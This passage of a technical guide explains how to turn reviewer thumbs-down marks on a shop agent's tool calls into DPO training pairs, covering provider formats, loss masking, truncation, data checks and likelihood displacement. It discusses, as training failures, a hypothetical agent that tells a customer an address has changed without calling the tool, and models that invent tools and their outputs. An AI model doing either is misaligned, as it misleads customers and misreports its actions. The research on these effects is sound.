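  "chosen": [
    {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "update_address",
      "arguments": {"order_id": 1182, "address": "14 Elm Street"}}}]}
  ],
  "rejected": [
    {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"type": "function", "function": {
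      "name": "cancel_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1182}}}]}
  ],
  "tools": [
    {"type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "get_order", "description": "Looks up an order.",
      "parameters": {"type": "object",
        "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"}},
        "required": ["order_id"]}}},
    {"type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "update_address", "description": "Changes the delivery address.",
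      "parameters": {"type": "object",
        "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"},
                       "address": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["order_id", "address"]}}},
    {"type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "cancel_order", "description": "Cancels an order.",
      "parameters": {"type": "object",
        "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"}},
        "required": ["order_id"]}}}
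  ]
}
```

The agent also made the `get_order` call, but that call belongs in the prompt because it came before the decision the reviewer marked. The `tools` field describes each tool in JSON Schema, a standard way to specify a function's arguments and their types. Although `tools` is a separate field, it is part of the prompt because the software normally copies the tool descriptions into the system message.

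### The same record in OpenAI's format

OpenAI uses different field names. The prompt and the tool list go together in `input`, and the responses are `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output`:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "messages": [
      {"role": "system", "content": "You are the shop's customer-service agent."},
      {"role": "user", "content": "Please send order 1182 to 14 Elm Street instead."},
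      {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_1", "type": "function",
        "function": {"name": "get_order", "arguments": "{\"order_id\": 1182}"}}]},
      {"role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_1",
       "content": "{\"order_id\": 1182, \"status\": \"processing\"}"}
    ],
    "tools": [...],
    "parallel_tool_calls": false
  },
  "preferred_output": [
    {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_2", "type": "function",
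      "function": {"name": "update_address",
        "arguments": "{\"order_id\": 1182, \"address\": \"14 Elm Street\"}"}}]}
  ],
  "non_preferred_output": [
    {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_2", "type": "function",
      "function": {"name": "cancel_order", "arguments": "{\"order_id\": 1182}"}}]}
  ]
}
```

The three dots stand for the same tool list as before. Each call now has an ID, which the tool's result repeats. The arguments are stored as a JSON string, which is why they contain backslashes, whereas TRL's examples store them as ordinary fields. Converting records between the two formats therefore includes converting the arguments.

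These field names also appear in Together AI's *Data preparation*, Fireworks AI's *Preference Optimization with DPO or ORPO*, and Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)*, the guide to training OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For Amazon's Nova models, AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* instead puts everything in one conversation, whose last assistant message contains a list of two `candidates` labelled "preferred" and "non-preferred".

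| Format | Conversation before the response | Roles | Tool calls | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | Several turns | system, user, assistant, tool | Yes | One or more messages, which may include tool results |
| OpenAI | "One-turn conversations" | system, user and assistant in the examples | Tool list accepted, no example of a call | The last assistant message |
| Azure (Microsoft) | System message and first user message | system and user in the prompt, assistant and tool in the response | Tool list accepted, no example of a call | At least one assistant message, tool results allowed |
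| Together AI | Several turns | system, user, assistant, tool | Yes | Exactly one assistant message |
| Fireworks AI | "One-turn conversations" | system, user, assistant | Tool list accepted, but message content must be text | One assistant message |
| Amazon Nova (AWS) | Several turns | system, user, assistant | Not mentioned | Two candidates, text only |

Only TRL and Together AI clearly accept the record of the cancelled order. Together AI's *Function-calling fine-tuning* includes an example with a tool call as the preferred output and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" as the non-preferred output. Fireworks AI lists no role for the result of `get_order`. A developer could paste the result into a user message, but the agent would then train on a prompt that it never receives in deployment.

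"One-turn conversations" could rule out any earlier exchange, or it could just mean that training covers one response per record. A trial upload is the easiest way to find out, and Fireworks AI accepts files with as few as three examples. For useful training, AWS recommends at least 1,000 pairs, and OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands.

Google's format attaches a score to each response. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals that a preference dataset can capture, but a click alone is not enough because each record needs two completions, one preferred and one not.

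OpenAI's format will probably remain in use after its fine-tuning service closes. OpenAI is winding the service down and will accept jobs from eligible existing customers only until January 6, 2027. On May 7, 2026, it cut off organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that date is January 14, 2027, so a version fine-tuned on the last possible day would work for about a week.

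Azure has its own schedule for the same models. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could keep using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends, but that new customers had to start fine-tuning these models by March 31.

### Explicit and implicit prompts

The record of the cancelled order has an explicit prompt, meaning the prompt has its own field. Many public datasets have only `chosen` and `rejected` fields, each containing a whole conversation from the first message to the response. Their prompt is implicit, so the training program has to extract it. Hugging Face recommends explicit prompts for DPO and implicit ones for training reward models.

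Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* documents the function that does this in TRL, `extract_prompt`. It compares the two conversations message by message from the start, moves the longest shared opening into `prompt` and leaves the rest as the two responses. For the cancelled order, both conversations begin with the same system message, request, `get_order` call and result, so the function would recover exactly the prompt shown above.

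The shared prompt can be lost if the two conversations differ early on. For example, if the system message contains the time and the chosen action comes from a later replay, the first messages differ, so the conversations have no common opening. TRL would then treat both complete conversations as responses, and training would adjust the probability of the system message and the customer's request along with the tool call.

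Plain text has a different problem, because the program compares characters rather than messages. If the chosen call is `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` and the rejected call differs only in the order number, 1128, the texts match up to the digits 11, so the prompt would end in the middle of the number. A tokenizer that normally splits 1182 into 118 and 2 would have to split it into 11 and 82, and the agent would train on tokens it doesn't normally produce. Explicit prompts avoid both problems.

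### From messages to tokens

A language model reads one long sequence of tokens, so a list of messages must first be converted. The chat template, a short script that comes with each model, joins the messages in order, adds markers to show where each role begins and ends, and inserts the tool list. Hugging Face shows that the text of a prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so whatever follows is the model's response. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens.

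The training program must find exactly where the prompt ends. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, applies the template once to the prompt alone and once to the prompt with each response, then removes the prompt's text from the start of each longer text. This works only if the longer text begins with the prompt's text, and the library has an error message for when it doesn't. Some templates delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns when a new message arrives, so adding a response can change the text before it. Hugging Face calls a template prefix-preserving if adding a tool message leaves the earlier text unchanged.

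Splitting the text into pieces before tokenizing it can also produce different tokens for the same characters. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* points out that popular training frameworks tokenize pieces separately and join the results, while the server that runs the finished model may tokenize the whole text at once. The page recommends decoding some training data into text to see what the model receives.

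Each pair then becomes two sequences, one with the prompt followed by the chosen response and one with the same prompt followed by the rejected response. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.collate_fn* places them next to each other in the batch, so a batch of 64 pairs contains 128 sequences.

The last part is the loss mask, a list with a 1 or 0 for each token. Only tokens marked 1 count towards the response's log-probability. The model still reads the tokens marked 0, but training doesn't directly raise or lower their probability. If the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the two calls have 30 and 20, the two sequences total 6,050 tokens, of which only 50 count.

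### When the response doesn't fit

TRL's default settings can remove the response from a pair with a long prompt. Unless the developer changes `max_length`, TRL cuts each sequence to 1,024 tokens by removing tokens from the end, where the response is. In the example with 3,000 prompt tokens, it would remove both calls. An empty response has a log-probability of zero in both models, so the margin stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.693. The pair then has no effect on training, and the run continues without an error.

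Cutting tokens from the start would keep the response but remove the system message and the tools. It also caused a bug in an older version of the library. *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, by jdebaer, describes batches in which short sequences were padded on the right. Keeping only the last 1,024 tokens could then leave only padding, with a mask of zeros, and the logs showed NaN ("not a number") instead of a value. Hugging Face now plans to remove the `keep_end` option.

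In the discussion under a proposed change to TRL by albertvillanova (2026), *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, another developer compared how several other libraries handle pairs that are too long. Most cut the end by default, as TRL does. OpenRLHF also adds an end marker to the cut text, which makes a half-finished call look complete. Axolotl drops the pairs instead, and the developers agreed that TRL should offer this option too. Dropping is better for tool calls, since half a call is useless as a training example.

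In long-context jobs that train only a small set of added weights (LoRA), the hosted service Together AI splits the context length evenly between the chosen and rejected responses. With a 32,000-token context, each side has 16,000 tokens for its response and its own copy of the prompt.

### Tool results inside a response

In a step-level pair, such as the cancelled-order example, each response ends with the tool call and so contains no tool results. Responses in a trajectory-level pair do contain tool results, which the mask should exclude because the agent didn't write them.

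TRL's DPO code doesn't mask out tool results. In the version that albertvillanova proposed to change in spring 2026, the mask is 0 for every prompt token and 1 for every later token, whatever its role. The Hugging Face documentation for the DPO trainer lists no setting for excluding tool results.

| Part of the sequence | Written by | Mask it should have | Mask in TRL's DPO code |
|---|---|---|---|
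| System message, tool list, request | Developer and customer | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier calls and results in the prompt | Agent and order system | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call in the response | Agent | 1 | 1 |
| Tool result in the response | Order system | 0 | 1 |
| Next tool call in the response | Agent | 1 | 1 |

The same rule applies to SFT, and Verma explains the harm of breaking it. A model that trains on tool results learns to predict them, and may then invent a page or a confirmation instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. The loss still falls smoothly, so the problem doesn't show up in the training logs.

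In DPO, unmasked results also distort the margin. Suppose the chosen run contains 400 tokens of order records, and training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01. That adds 4 to the run's log-probability and, with β at 0.1, adds 0.4 to the margin. In the running example, a margin of 0.4 was enough to make the correct call as probable as the cancellation. The loss would fall by the same amount here without any change in the agent's behaviour. Similar records in the rejected run would offset some of this, but diverging runs rarely return the same results.

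Together AI avoids the problem by allowing only one assistant message per response. Microsoft's guide permits tool messages in a response but doesn't mention whether training masks them. A developer who wants whole-run pairs should ask the provider or run a small test first.

Software designed to mask tool results can still do it incorrectly. shanghongsim (2026) reported in *Extend DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM to support correct tool result masking*, a proposed fix to the training library Oumi, that one of Oumi's components happened to mask tool results correctly for some templates, such as Qwen's, but consistently got them wrong for Llama's. Verma describes a related fault in TRL's SFT trainer, which has a setting for training only on the assistant's tokens. This setting relies on special markers in the chat template to find those tokens, and Qwen3.5's template has none. Depending on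 the version, the program either stops with an error or masks every token, leaving nothing to train on. Hugging Face now supplies corrected templates for common model families.

Those templates don't help with DPO, because its trainer doesn't have that setting. The simplest solution is to use step-level pairs. Otherwise the developer can replace TRL's data collator, the component that assembles each batch, with one that builds a proper mask. Verma recommends marking each piece of text as the agent's or the environment's while assembling the run, since it is hard to tell them apart afterwards. Before training, the program should check that the mask is as long as the token list, isn't all zeros and has zeros for every tool result.

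### What to log when somebody presses the button

By the time a reviewer presses thumbs-down, the agent may have taken several more steps. The software therefore has to save the state whenever the agent acts, and the click only adds the mark, the reason and the correction. For the cancelled order, the finished log entry might look like this, with dots in place of the messages and tools already shown:

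```json
{
  "run": "a81f", "step": 2, "time": "2026-11-12T14:02:07Z",
  "model": "shop-agent-v14",
  "state": {"messages": [...], "tools": [...]},
  "prompt_tokens": 412,
  "raw_action": "{\"name\": \"cancel_order\", \"arguments\": {\"order_id\": 1182}}",
  "mark": "down",
  "last_step_shown": 2,
  "reason": "Wrong tool. The customer wanted a new address.",
  "correction": {"name": "update_address",
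                 "arguments": {"order_id": 1182, "address": "14 Elm Street"}}
}
```

The state should be a copy of what the software sent to the model, not a reconstruction from the order database, which may have changed since. The copy can be checked later against the number of prompt tokens.

The raw action is the text exactly as the model wrote it. A log that stores only the parsed call omits formatting mistakes, such as a missing bracket, and any text the model wrote before the call.

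The developer can use the model version to find out which chat template was in use, how old the mistake is, and which model to use as the reference.

`last_step_shown` records how much of the run the reviewer had seen. If it is higher than the step under review, the reviewer may have judged the action by its consequences. The reason helps separate complaints about tool choice from complaints about tone or company policy.

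A short program turns each thumbs-down into a record:

```python
import json

def message(action):
    return [{"role": "assistant",
             "tool_calls": [{"type": "function", "function": action}]}]

def to_record(entry):
    marked = message(json.loads(entry["raw_action"]))
    shared = {"prompt": entry["state"]["messages"],
              "tools": entry["state"]["tools"]}
    if entry["correction"] is None:
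        return {**shared, "completion": marked, "label": False}
    return {**shared, "chosen": message(entry["correction"]), "rejected": marked}
```

If there is a correction, the program returns the DPO record shown earlier. If not, it returns what Hugging Face calls an unpaired preference, which has a prompt, one `completion` and a `label` that is false for a thumbs-down. These records are for KTO, so they belong in a separate file. TRL also has a function that splits each preference pair into a good and a bad example for KTO.

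This program is written for an agent that outputs only the call. Many agents reason first, and the log then contains reasoning that leads to `cancel_order`. If the rejected response keeps its reasoning and the reviewer's correction has none, every pair will also train the agent to stop reasoning. Deleting the reasoning from both responses removes the imbalance, but Together AI warns that training a reasoning model on data without reasoning can weaken its ability to reason. Together AI's format has a `reasoning` field for both responses. The better solution is to add a few sentences of reasoning to the chosen response that lead to the corrected call, written either by the reviewer or by a model whose text a reviewer checks.

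### Checks before training

Upload tools catch only crude errors. Together AI provides a check that runs on the developer's computer and tests whether the file has the right character encoding, valid JSON on each line, enough lines, and an acceptable size. After the upload, its server checks the roles and other requirements. According to Together AI's *fine tuning update*, the service also verifies that every tool call matches a tool in the list. A file with all the chosen and rejected responses swapped would still pass all these checks.

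The developer can catch several other faults by applying the model's own chat template to each record and examining the resulting text:

```python
def check(pair, tokenizer, max_length):
    prompt, tools = pair["prompt"], pair["tools"]
    names = {t["function"]["name"] for t in tools}
    start = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        prompt, tools=tools, add_generation_prompt=True, tokenize=False)
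    texts = []
    for side in ("chosen", "rejected"):
        response = pair[side]
        assert response[0]["role"] == "assistant"     # prompt not repeated
        for m in response:
            for c in m.get("tool_calls") or []:
                assert c["function"]["name"] in names # tool exists
        text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
            prompt + response, tools=tools, tokenize=False)
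        assert text.startswith(start)                 # same opening
        ids = tokenizer(text, add_special_tokens=False)["input_ids"]
        assert len(ids) <= max_length                 # nothing cut off
        texts.append(text)
    assert texts[0] != texts[1]                       # responses differ
```

A repeated prompt is a common fault because so many public datasets have implicit prompts. In *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the user qxakshat asked about a dataset that had the question in a `prompt` field and again at the start of both responses. lewtun, a TRL developer, confirmed that the library expects the question only once. If the copies are left in, they cancel in the DPO loss like any common opening, so the loss looks normal. But the model learns which action to take after reading the same request twice, which never happens in use.

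Two identical responses always have a margin of zero, so they waste computing time but do no harm. Comparing the finished texts is more reliable than comparing the JSON, because not every chat template supports tool calls. A template that ignores them would turn both `update_address` and `cancel_order` into the same empty message, and every pair in the file would fail the last test.

Truncated history is harder to detect, since a shortened prompt is still valid. Logging software may keep only the first few hundred characters of a tool result, or only the last ten messages. If the order's status was in the missing part, the chosen action would look like a guess, and the agent would learn to change addresses without checking whether the order has shipped. To find truncated records, the developer can apply the template again, count the tokens and look into every record where the number differs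 from the token count saved in the log. The opposite mistake is to restore messages that the agent's own software had removed to save space. The prompt should contain what the model received, even if that was incomplete.

**Both calls must use the same syntax.** If the rejected call comes from the log as `cancel_order(1182)` and the chosen call is in JSON, DPO will mostly teach the agent to write JSON. If an expert model supplied the correction, the developer has to translate it. Verma, who uses runs by Anthropic's Claude to train a different model, converts tool names, argument structure and markers into that model's format. Smaller differences, such as argument order or spacing, also matter. Arguments stored as text, as in OpenAI's format, can end up with extra quotation marks and backslashes if the chat template expects ordinary fields.

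Loading the file can introduce differences as well. Versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library before 4.8 have no data type for free-form JSON and may give every call in a column the same set of arguments, filling in missing ones with empty values. The call `cancel_order(1182)` could end up with an empty `address` argument that the agent never wrote. The check should run on the loaded data, not on the original file.

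If the program saves the conversation at the moment of the click, the prompt may include messages that came after the marked action, such as the result of the cancellation or the customer's complaint. The agent will then learn to choose well only after somebody has told it what went wrong. A program can compare timestamps and reject any prompt with a message later than the marked action, but it can't detect a hint that a developer forgot to remove from the system message. In its example, OpenAI generates the friendly and the blunt answers under two different system messages, then correctly saves both under a third, neutral one.

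The running example contains a customer's address, and real logs also include names, phone numbers and payment details. A model can memorise such details and repeat them to someone else, so Verma removes user data before a run enters the training set. This takes some care with agents, because the details often reappear as arguments. If the developer replaces "14 Elm Street" with a placeholder in the customer's request but not in the chosen call, the agent learns to produce an address that nobody gave it. If the placeholder appears in both places, the agent may learn to write placeholders. It is safer to substitute the same invented address in the request, the tool results and both responses, and then run the checks again.

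## What training on pairs changes in the model

A developer adds the pair for the cancelled order so that the agent will call `update_address` in that state. But the DPO loss measures only the gap between the two actions, and training can widen that gap just by making `cancel_order` less probable. Hugging Face says this is what typically happens. The agent can therefore learn to avoid `cancel_order` without learning to call `update_address`.

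### When both actions become less probable

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen action becomes less likely. In the earlier example, training moved the log-probability of `update_address` from −12 to −11 and that of `cancel_order` from −8 to −13. Suppose it moves them to −14 and −20 instead. With β at 0.1, the chosen action's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−14 + 12) = −0.2 and the rejected action's is 0.1 × (−20 + 8) = −1.2. The margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.313, both better than the earlier 0.6 and 0.437, even though `update_address` has only $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its former probability.

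Pal and colleagues described this problem in February 2024 and proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive. Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term for cases where the loss falls but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than before training. The problem is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

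Some reports use the term "likelihood displacement" more loosely. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that read images, describes a DPO run in which the chosen reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. A positive reward means that the chosen responses were still more probable than at the start, so this run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition.

Whatever probability the two actions lose goes to other actions, which is easier to see with larger numbers. Suppose the agent has three likely actions in some state, and training changes their probabilities as follows:

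| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `cancel_order` (rejected) | 50% | 1% |
| `update_address` (chosen) | 30% | 20% |
| Telling the customer that the address has changed, without calling a tool | 20% | 79% |

The margin is 0.35, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.533, and the pair counts as correct in the training log. But the agent now usually lies to the customer. Nobody rated that action, so the loss doesn't include it.

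### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability lost by the chosen response moves to responses about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To show that catastrophic displacement can happen even with simple data, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

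The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector and multiplies this by a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The score of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

If a model placed the three words on a single scale, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, the direction from "Never" to "No" would be −1 − (−2) = 1. Each word's score would change by its position times this direction, which gives 1, −1 and −2. "No" would gain on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" would gain on both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same can happen when the chosen and rejected responses are similar.

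For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors that the model computes along the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses became more likely in low-scoring groups and less likely in high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict these drops. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from how much text two tool calls share, but can compute the score by running the model once over the data.

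Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusing. The models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. A shop could repeat this mistake by pairing a polite refusal to redirect a stranger's parcel with a curt one.

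DPO often shifts probability toward outputs the model already favoured, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it on Pythia-410M, a small model, with Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of unrelated responses by 27.55, while the log-probability of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85. But for LLaMA-7B, the log-probability of chosen responses hardly changed on the same data (−0.06) and rose by 1.13 on another dataset. Displacement depends on both the model and the data, so a developer has to measure it in each run.

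It probably matters more for tool calls than for chat, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that few responses to such problems are correct. Tool calls are similar in that most possible arguments to `update_address` are wrong.

### What each half of the pair contributes

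*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a test similar to the running example. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on 549 pairs, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term on the chosen response. Of these pairs, 171 contrasted a correct tool call with the same call under a random wrong tool name. The rest contrasted detailed answers about company filings with vaguer ones. At least 96% of the margin came from the rejected responses losing probability. On the tool pairs, the chosen calls contributed only about 1.4% of the margin.

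This model had already learned to make tool calls during SFT and got 98.75% of them right in a separate test before DPO began. When the right action is already the most likely alternative, learning to avoid the wrong one may be enough. It isn't enough in the running example, because the agent would write the correct call only about once in 160,000 attempts. Lowering the probability of `cancel_order` still leaves many other actions more likely than the correct call.

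The rejected half of the loss may still be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected the final model's answers to prompts outside the training set. At each saved checkpoint, they computed the gradients of the chosen and rejected halves separately and checked whether each pointed towards those answers. The chosen half contributed more to the movement towards the final answers for prompts similar to the training data. For prompts from another dataset, it contributed more early in training, but the rejected half contributed more later.

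Removing the rejected half of the pair early in training, or the chosen half late in training, lowered the model's win rate, even though each half was pushing the model away from its final answers at that stage. Each half seems to limit the other's effect. Wang and colleagues also shifted the weight gradually from the chosen half to the rejected half, which improved win rates on all three models they tested. Their probe measured what moved the model towards its final answers, but not whether those answers were good.

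Although the rejected response has a large effect on the margin, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most for the trained model's performance and that the quality of the rejected ones mattered less. Geng and colleagues' results with weak chosen responses complicate this, but for a tool call it seems sound to prioritize getting the chosen action right. Replacing the rejected action with one that is wrong in a slightly different way does little harm, whereas a wrong chosen action trains the agent to make a mistake.

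### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is the SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight α. DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response's implicit reward is negative. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit the rejected response's influence. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

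$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ at 0.5, this mixture can never fall below half of the reference model's probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.069 with β at 0.1. Here are the losses for the two outcomes of the running example:

| Loss | Before training | Log-probabilities −11 and −13 | Log-probabilities −14 and −20 |
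|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
| DPO with SFT term (α = 1) | 12.69 | 11.44 | 14.31 |
| DPO-Positive (penalty weight 10) | 0.693 | 0.437 | 1.313 |
| Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.761 |

Plain DPO gives its lowest loss to the displaced model in the last column, while the other three give that model a higher loss than they give the untrained model.

**The SFT term can outweigh the DPO term.** Cho and colleagues point out that with β at 0.1 and α at 1, it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. In a deliberately long run of 100 passes through a small dataset, it drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. In their analysis, the combined loss had nearly the same shape as plain DPO's when α was 0.1 or less. The SFT term also trains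 the agent to copy everything in the chosen response, including an expert's odd phrasing. But an agent that has rarely produced the right call needs some imitation, and Agentic-DPO performed much worse without its SFT anchor.

A large enough drop in the rejected action's probability can outweigh DPO-Positive's penalty. In the example, if `cancel_order` lost more than 22 units of log-probability instead of 12, the loss would again be lower than before training, even with `update_address` at 13.5% of its starting probability. In a toy experiment, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the chosen response from becoming less probable but sometimes hardly raised its probability.

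Bounded-DPO guarantees that if a single pair's loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half when λ is 0.5. Real training uses many pairs at once, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Bounded-DPO also pushes less strongly against the rejected response than DPO does. Once `cancel_order` has lost 99% of its probability, the push is only about 1% as strong as DPO's. The agent began with odds of 55 to 1 in favour of cancelling, so cutting those odds by a factor of 100 would leave the correct call less than twice as probable as the cancellation.

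On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Bounded-DPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model to 74.3, compared with 72.7 for DPO, 72.5 for DPO-Positive and 73.5 for DPO with an SFT term. It also did best on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the rejected response's influence only after that response has become improbable. It multiplies that influence by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the response's average token probability. If the `cancel_order` call has eight tokens, the multiplier is almost exactly 1 when the call's log-probability is −8 and 0.29 when it is −20. The table shows how much several methods changed each quantity on Pythia-410M, in log-probability.

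| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but the chosen responses lost probability with one and gained it with the other. The methods that preserved the probability of the chosen responses all had smaller margins than DPO, so a developer who picked the run with the largest margin would pick the worst one here. Mouiche and Bahi's evidence that preserving this probability improves the model's answers is weak, because they used only 30 prompts and relied on models to judge the answers.

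Developers can also remove the pairs that cause the trouble. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose more than with an SFT term on all the data. But few developers have enough hand-corrected tool calls to discard 95% of them.

### Length

A longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can change. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token chosen response gains 2 and a 100-token rejected response gains 1. With β at 0.1, the margin grows by 0.1 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Liu and colleagues list length bias among the known issues that DPO variants try to address.

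Yuan used length normalisation, which averages over tokens, because the chosen prose answers were about twice as long as the rejected ones, and the model could otherwise have distinguished them by length alone. Besides affecting shared openings, normalisation changes the scale of the margin. Yuan's final margin of about 7, with β at 0.5, means that the rejected responses became on average a million times less probable per token. Without normalisation, the same margin would mean a far smaller change per token, so normalised and unnormalised margins aren't directly comparable.

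Hugging Face's software offers normalisation under the name `sigmoid_norm`. Another setting, `ld_alpha`, reduces the weight of tokens in the longer response that fall beyond the length of the shorter one. At zero, those tokens have no weight, which may suit chat but is a poor choice for tool calls. If `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` has 20 tokens and `cancel_order(1182)` has 10, the last 10 tokens of the first call, which contain the new address, have no weight.

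Neither setting changes the data, so if reviewers usually write longer messages than the agent does, an SFT term will still train the agent to write more.

### Wrong labels

A mislabelled pair gains influence as the model improves. Once the model has learned the right preference, correctly labelled pairs have large margins and small weights in the gradient, while a reversed pair has a negative margin and a weight near 1. Suppose 100 reviewers compare the same two actions and 10 of them label the pair wrongly. The gradients cancel at a margin of 2.2, where each of the 90 correct labels has a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 wrong ones has a weight of 0.9. If each pair has only one label, a wrong label has no correct labels for the same pair to offset it, and the model may memorise it.

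Robust DPO, another option in Hugging Face's software, corrects for this if the developer can estimate the share of reversed labels, ε. With $\mathcal{L}(m)$ for the ordinary loss at margin $m$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a margin of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.437 for a correct label and 1.037 for a reversed one. With ε at 0.1, the corrected losses are 0.362 and 1.112. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the corrected losses average 0.437, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

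The correction's subtracted term leaves the loss with no lower limit and keeps the gradient weight from dropping below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here. Training therefore keeps updating the model on pairs it has already learned, which could make displacement worse. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Users who mark down justified refusals break that assumption, and finding the pairs they reversed takes a second reviewer.

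### Learning not to act

An agent that avoids a mistake can also become less useful. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied models that invent tools. They tested each model on requests it couldn't fulfil because it had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right answer was always to admit that the necessary tool was missing.

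One study used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made better at using tools but much worse at admitting when a tool was missing. The training used two kinds of pairs. When the tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one made up a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it and the rejected one refused to. This second kind was meant to keep the model from becoming passive.

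| Model | Invented or misused a tool, none available | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant one available | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO worked far better than instructing the model not to use missing tools, but it removed almost half of the reward that reinforcement learning had added. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, which goes beyond their evidence because they tried only one DPO recipe on one model. Still, the loss occurred even though the data included pairs that favoured using tools.

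The shop's training file also needs pairs in which `cancel_order` is the chosen action, because some customers do want to cancel. If every pair rejects that call, the agent may learn to avoid it even when a customer asks to cancel.

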